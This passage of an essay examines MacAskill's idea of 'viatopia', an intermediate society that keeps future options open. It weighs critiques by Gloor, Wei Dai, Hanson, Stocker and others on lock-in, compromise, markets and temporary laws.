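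In an essay that MichaelA excerpts, Lukas Gloor gives a further reason for caution. Gloor thinks that letting wiser descendants decide what to do is a weaker reason than it seems for people who mainly want to prevent suffering to focus on ensuring humanity's survival. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. The greater danger, in Gloor's view, is that events pass a point of no return without such people in control, and giving careful people more options does little to prevent that.

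### How would anyone know that society is on track?

David Mathers, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. They can identify some of its features without knowing which future is best, just as one can know that a teenager should learn to read. Hardly any good future is possible if everyone dies, and a permanent dictatorship would rule out most of the rest.

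It is harder to know whether better arguments are winning. In a comment on the same essay, Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. If a society gradually talked itself into a terrible mistake, its members would probably think they were making moral progress. Reformers can check whether dissenters publish safely, whether governments give up power when they lose elections, and whether legislators can still reverse major decisions. These are signs that a society can correct its mistakes, but not that it is doing so.

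Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, asked whether the idea was vacuous. MacAskill conceded that it is a framework for organising thought and "not the most substantive thing", but argued that it rules some things out. It counts against programming an AI with one moral theory and handing over control, which a utopian might favour, and against rushing to superintelligence for medical cures if this makes a permanently bad future more likely. These are real implications, though people could reach both without the concept of viatopia.

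### Guardians strong enough to keep options open

To keep its options open, a society has to lock in some institutions that stop anyone from permanently locking in its values. MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His example in the interview is the convention that wrote the US Constitution, whose members mostly agreed on procedures and left later generations room to argue and experiment. The Constitution also protected the slave trade for 20 years, which makes the example less reassuring.

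In his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to organise a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could itself fix values permanently. Stocker makes a related point in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, but whether to have one is just the kind of question people were supposed to reflect on first.

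An intermediate society might also need unpleasant policies. MacAskill suggested in his book that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others. *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how anyone could enforce such a limit without atrocities. The limit might also require the United States to turn immigrants away, although the book treats migration as evidence of which societies are better to live in.

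Ord's version avoids some of this because he would not set up a formal structure. He points out that moral thought has improved over the last three thousand years without one. But somebody would still need considerable power to stop every government and company from building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. The founders could divide this power among several bodies and make it easy to remove the people who hold it. That would make abuse less likely, but it would also help a determined faction end the reflection.

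According to the same critique, people might think less clearly if growth stopped. False beliefs lead to failure in engineering and commerce, and people who cannot become richer together are more likely to use moral arguments to fight over a fixed amount of wealth. This objection is stronger against a static long reflection than against viatopia, which includes material abundance and trade.

### People who would rather settle matters now

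Those who hold power at Q may already be sure what the best future is. MacAskill accepts that many people would not want to reflect. Religious believers might fear losing their faith, and future technology could let people shield themselves from opposing arguments. Others might be persuaded and still do nothing, as often happens now with arguments for giving to charity. He expects dictators to be worse than average, because ruthless people are more likely to gain absolute power and, once they have it, nobody dares to contradict them.

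For this reason, he wants power to be widely distributed, and he relies more on compromise than on everyone coming to agree. People who care most about the Earth could look after it, while those who want as many happy lives as possible could settle distant star systems. Each group might get nearly everything it wanted. In the example with three successors, a compromise worth 80 a year, whichever successor was best, would give Q a value of 3,600, and no one would have to find out which successor was best.

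MacAskill names two problems with this. Groups that want to fill the universe with different kinds of happiness have little to offer each other, since each wants all the resources. Trade also rewards threats. If people would pay to close cruel farms, someone could open an especially cruel one to be paid to close it. He told 80,000 Hours that such extortion was his biggest worry about the whole approach, and that working out a system that does not reward it is still a substantial project.

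Compromise also requires that nobody can do better by acting first. Stocker argues that a group has a selfish reason to break the reflection if it would gain a great deal by being the first to settle space. Others who expect this have a reason to move even sooner. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill says that if people cannot prevent someone from settling matters, he would at least push for open-minded and exploratory values.

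Who decides to build a viatopia also matters. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. This seems unfair as long as they only try to persuade people, but it would be a fair complaint if a few governments or companies used superintelligence to impose a viatopia on everyone else.

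### The people who wait

Delay harms people. In the invented example, people living under Q lose 20 a year compared with S. If AI could soon cure a disease, slowing AI down would mean that some patients die. MacAskill acknowledges that aiming for viatopia might delay such benefits, but thinks it more important to avoid a permanently bad future. The loss would also be smaller if AI shortened the reflection. Stocker considers this reply and points out that people would first have to build the necessary computers, and could make irreversible mistakes while doing so.

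A short reflection might also leave most people out. If AI systems could examine every moral theory in a week, few people would have time to follow the arguments, let alone change their minds. The rest would have to take the results on trust. This is close to what MacAskill rejected in 2018, when he said it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

### Would well-regulated markets do better?

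A commenter named Simon suggested that markets might be the best route to a good future. Governments would prevent any single superintelligence from dominating and tax harmful side effects such as pollution. Nobody would have to plan the destination, because it would emerge from what people chose to buy and sell. Simon argued that, according to economic theory, markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

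Ord replied that it shows much less. Under the first theorem of welfare economics, such markets reach a point at which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. This can be true even when one person owns nearly everything and billions are poor. Under the second theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, but only after a suitable transfer of wealth, which may have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, but still thought that markets, taxes and existing political institutions were a better starting point than a completely new design.

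That is sensible advice about where to start, and MacAskill's compromise also depends on trade. But markets respond only to those with something to spend. Future generations have nothing to spend, and AI systems that can suffer might have nothing either. Someone has to decide what to give them, and the taxes and transfers have to survive lobbying by the owners of superintelligence. So regulated markets could be part of a viatopia, but they would not replace the political institutions it needs.

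### Explicitly temporary commitments

When people don't know which decisions are right, they can at least avoid making them permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay in MacAskill's "Better Futures" series, proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them. This would matter more after AGI, because AI could potentially enforce a commitment indefinitely. The essay cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

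The period could last 20 years, or it could end once computers had done a set amount of calculation. A limit based on computation makes sense if AI could fit centuries of thought into a few years, but it would let whoever owned the most computers bring the deadline forward.

According to the essay, temporary commitments are most compelling where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide, as with the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. It also suggests them for a project to build AGI. Expiry clauses have a mixed record at ending ordinary laws, and in these areas a temporary rule can also have permanent effects. Suppose governments let companies mine asteroids for 20 years. By the time the permission expired, one company might be too rich and powerful for any government to stop. A 20-year ban would be much easier to reverse. The essay's other suggestions for space address this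 problem better, since they include restrictions that would begin automatically once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

Neither denying nor granting AI systems rights for a fixed term is safe. If governments denied them rights for 20 years and the systems could suffer, a later change in the law would not undo the suffering. If governments granted rights for 20 years, the protection would lapse unless legislators renewed it, and the renewal might come due when AI labour was most profitable.

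Not everything in a viatopia should expire. If its basic rules came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 5% chance each time that a majority would abandon them, the chance of losing them within a century would be about 23%. Policies should expire, but the rules that protect elections and free debate should be more durable. MacAskill warns that many of the essay's ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

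### Can there be a duty towards an unknown destination?

Gilabert's definition of a dynamic duty requires only that some good outcome become more achievable, so the duty can exist even if nobody can describe that outcome. Parents have a duty to educate their children without knowing what the children will do with their lives. Similarly, people today could owe later generations the ability to find and choose a good future.

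This duty is strongest where it forbids people from closing off options for everyone else. Nearly every moral view condemns causing human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, whichever future turns out to be best. People alive today also have their own reasons to avoid both, so they give up relatively little by doing so. The duty falls mainly on the few people who could cause either, such as the leaders of AI companies and powerful governments.

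It is much harder to show that ordinary people must accept a worse life for the sake of better choices later. The less talented worker in Marx's first phase can at least ask whether distribution by need is worth waiting for, but someone who goes without a medicine so that humanity can reflect cannot ask this about an unknown R. Better judgement could help people within decades, so the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, whom Stocker quotes, went too far in writing that an infinitely remote goal "is no goal, only a deception". Still, those who ask for the sacrifice should have to point to benefits that near. They should also have evidence that people at Q will choose better than people do now, because in the invented example Q was worse than S unless they did.

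It would also be hard to tell when the duty had been fulfilled, because someone could always call for more reflection. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that society should remain a viatopia forever and never settle on a final answer. Q would then be permanent, and its supporters would have to show that it was good enough to live in indefinitely.
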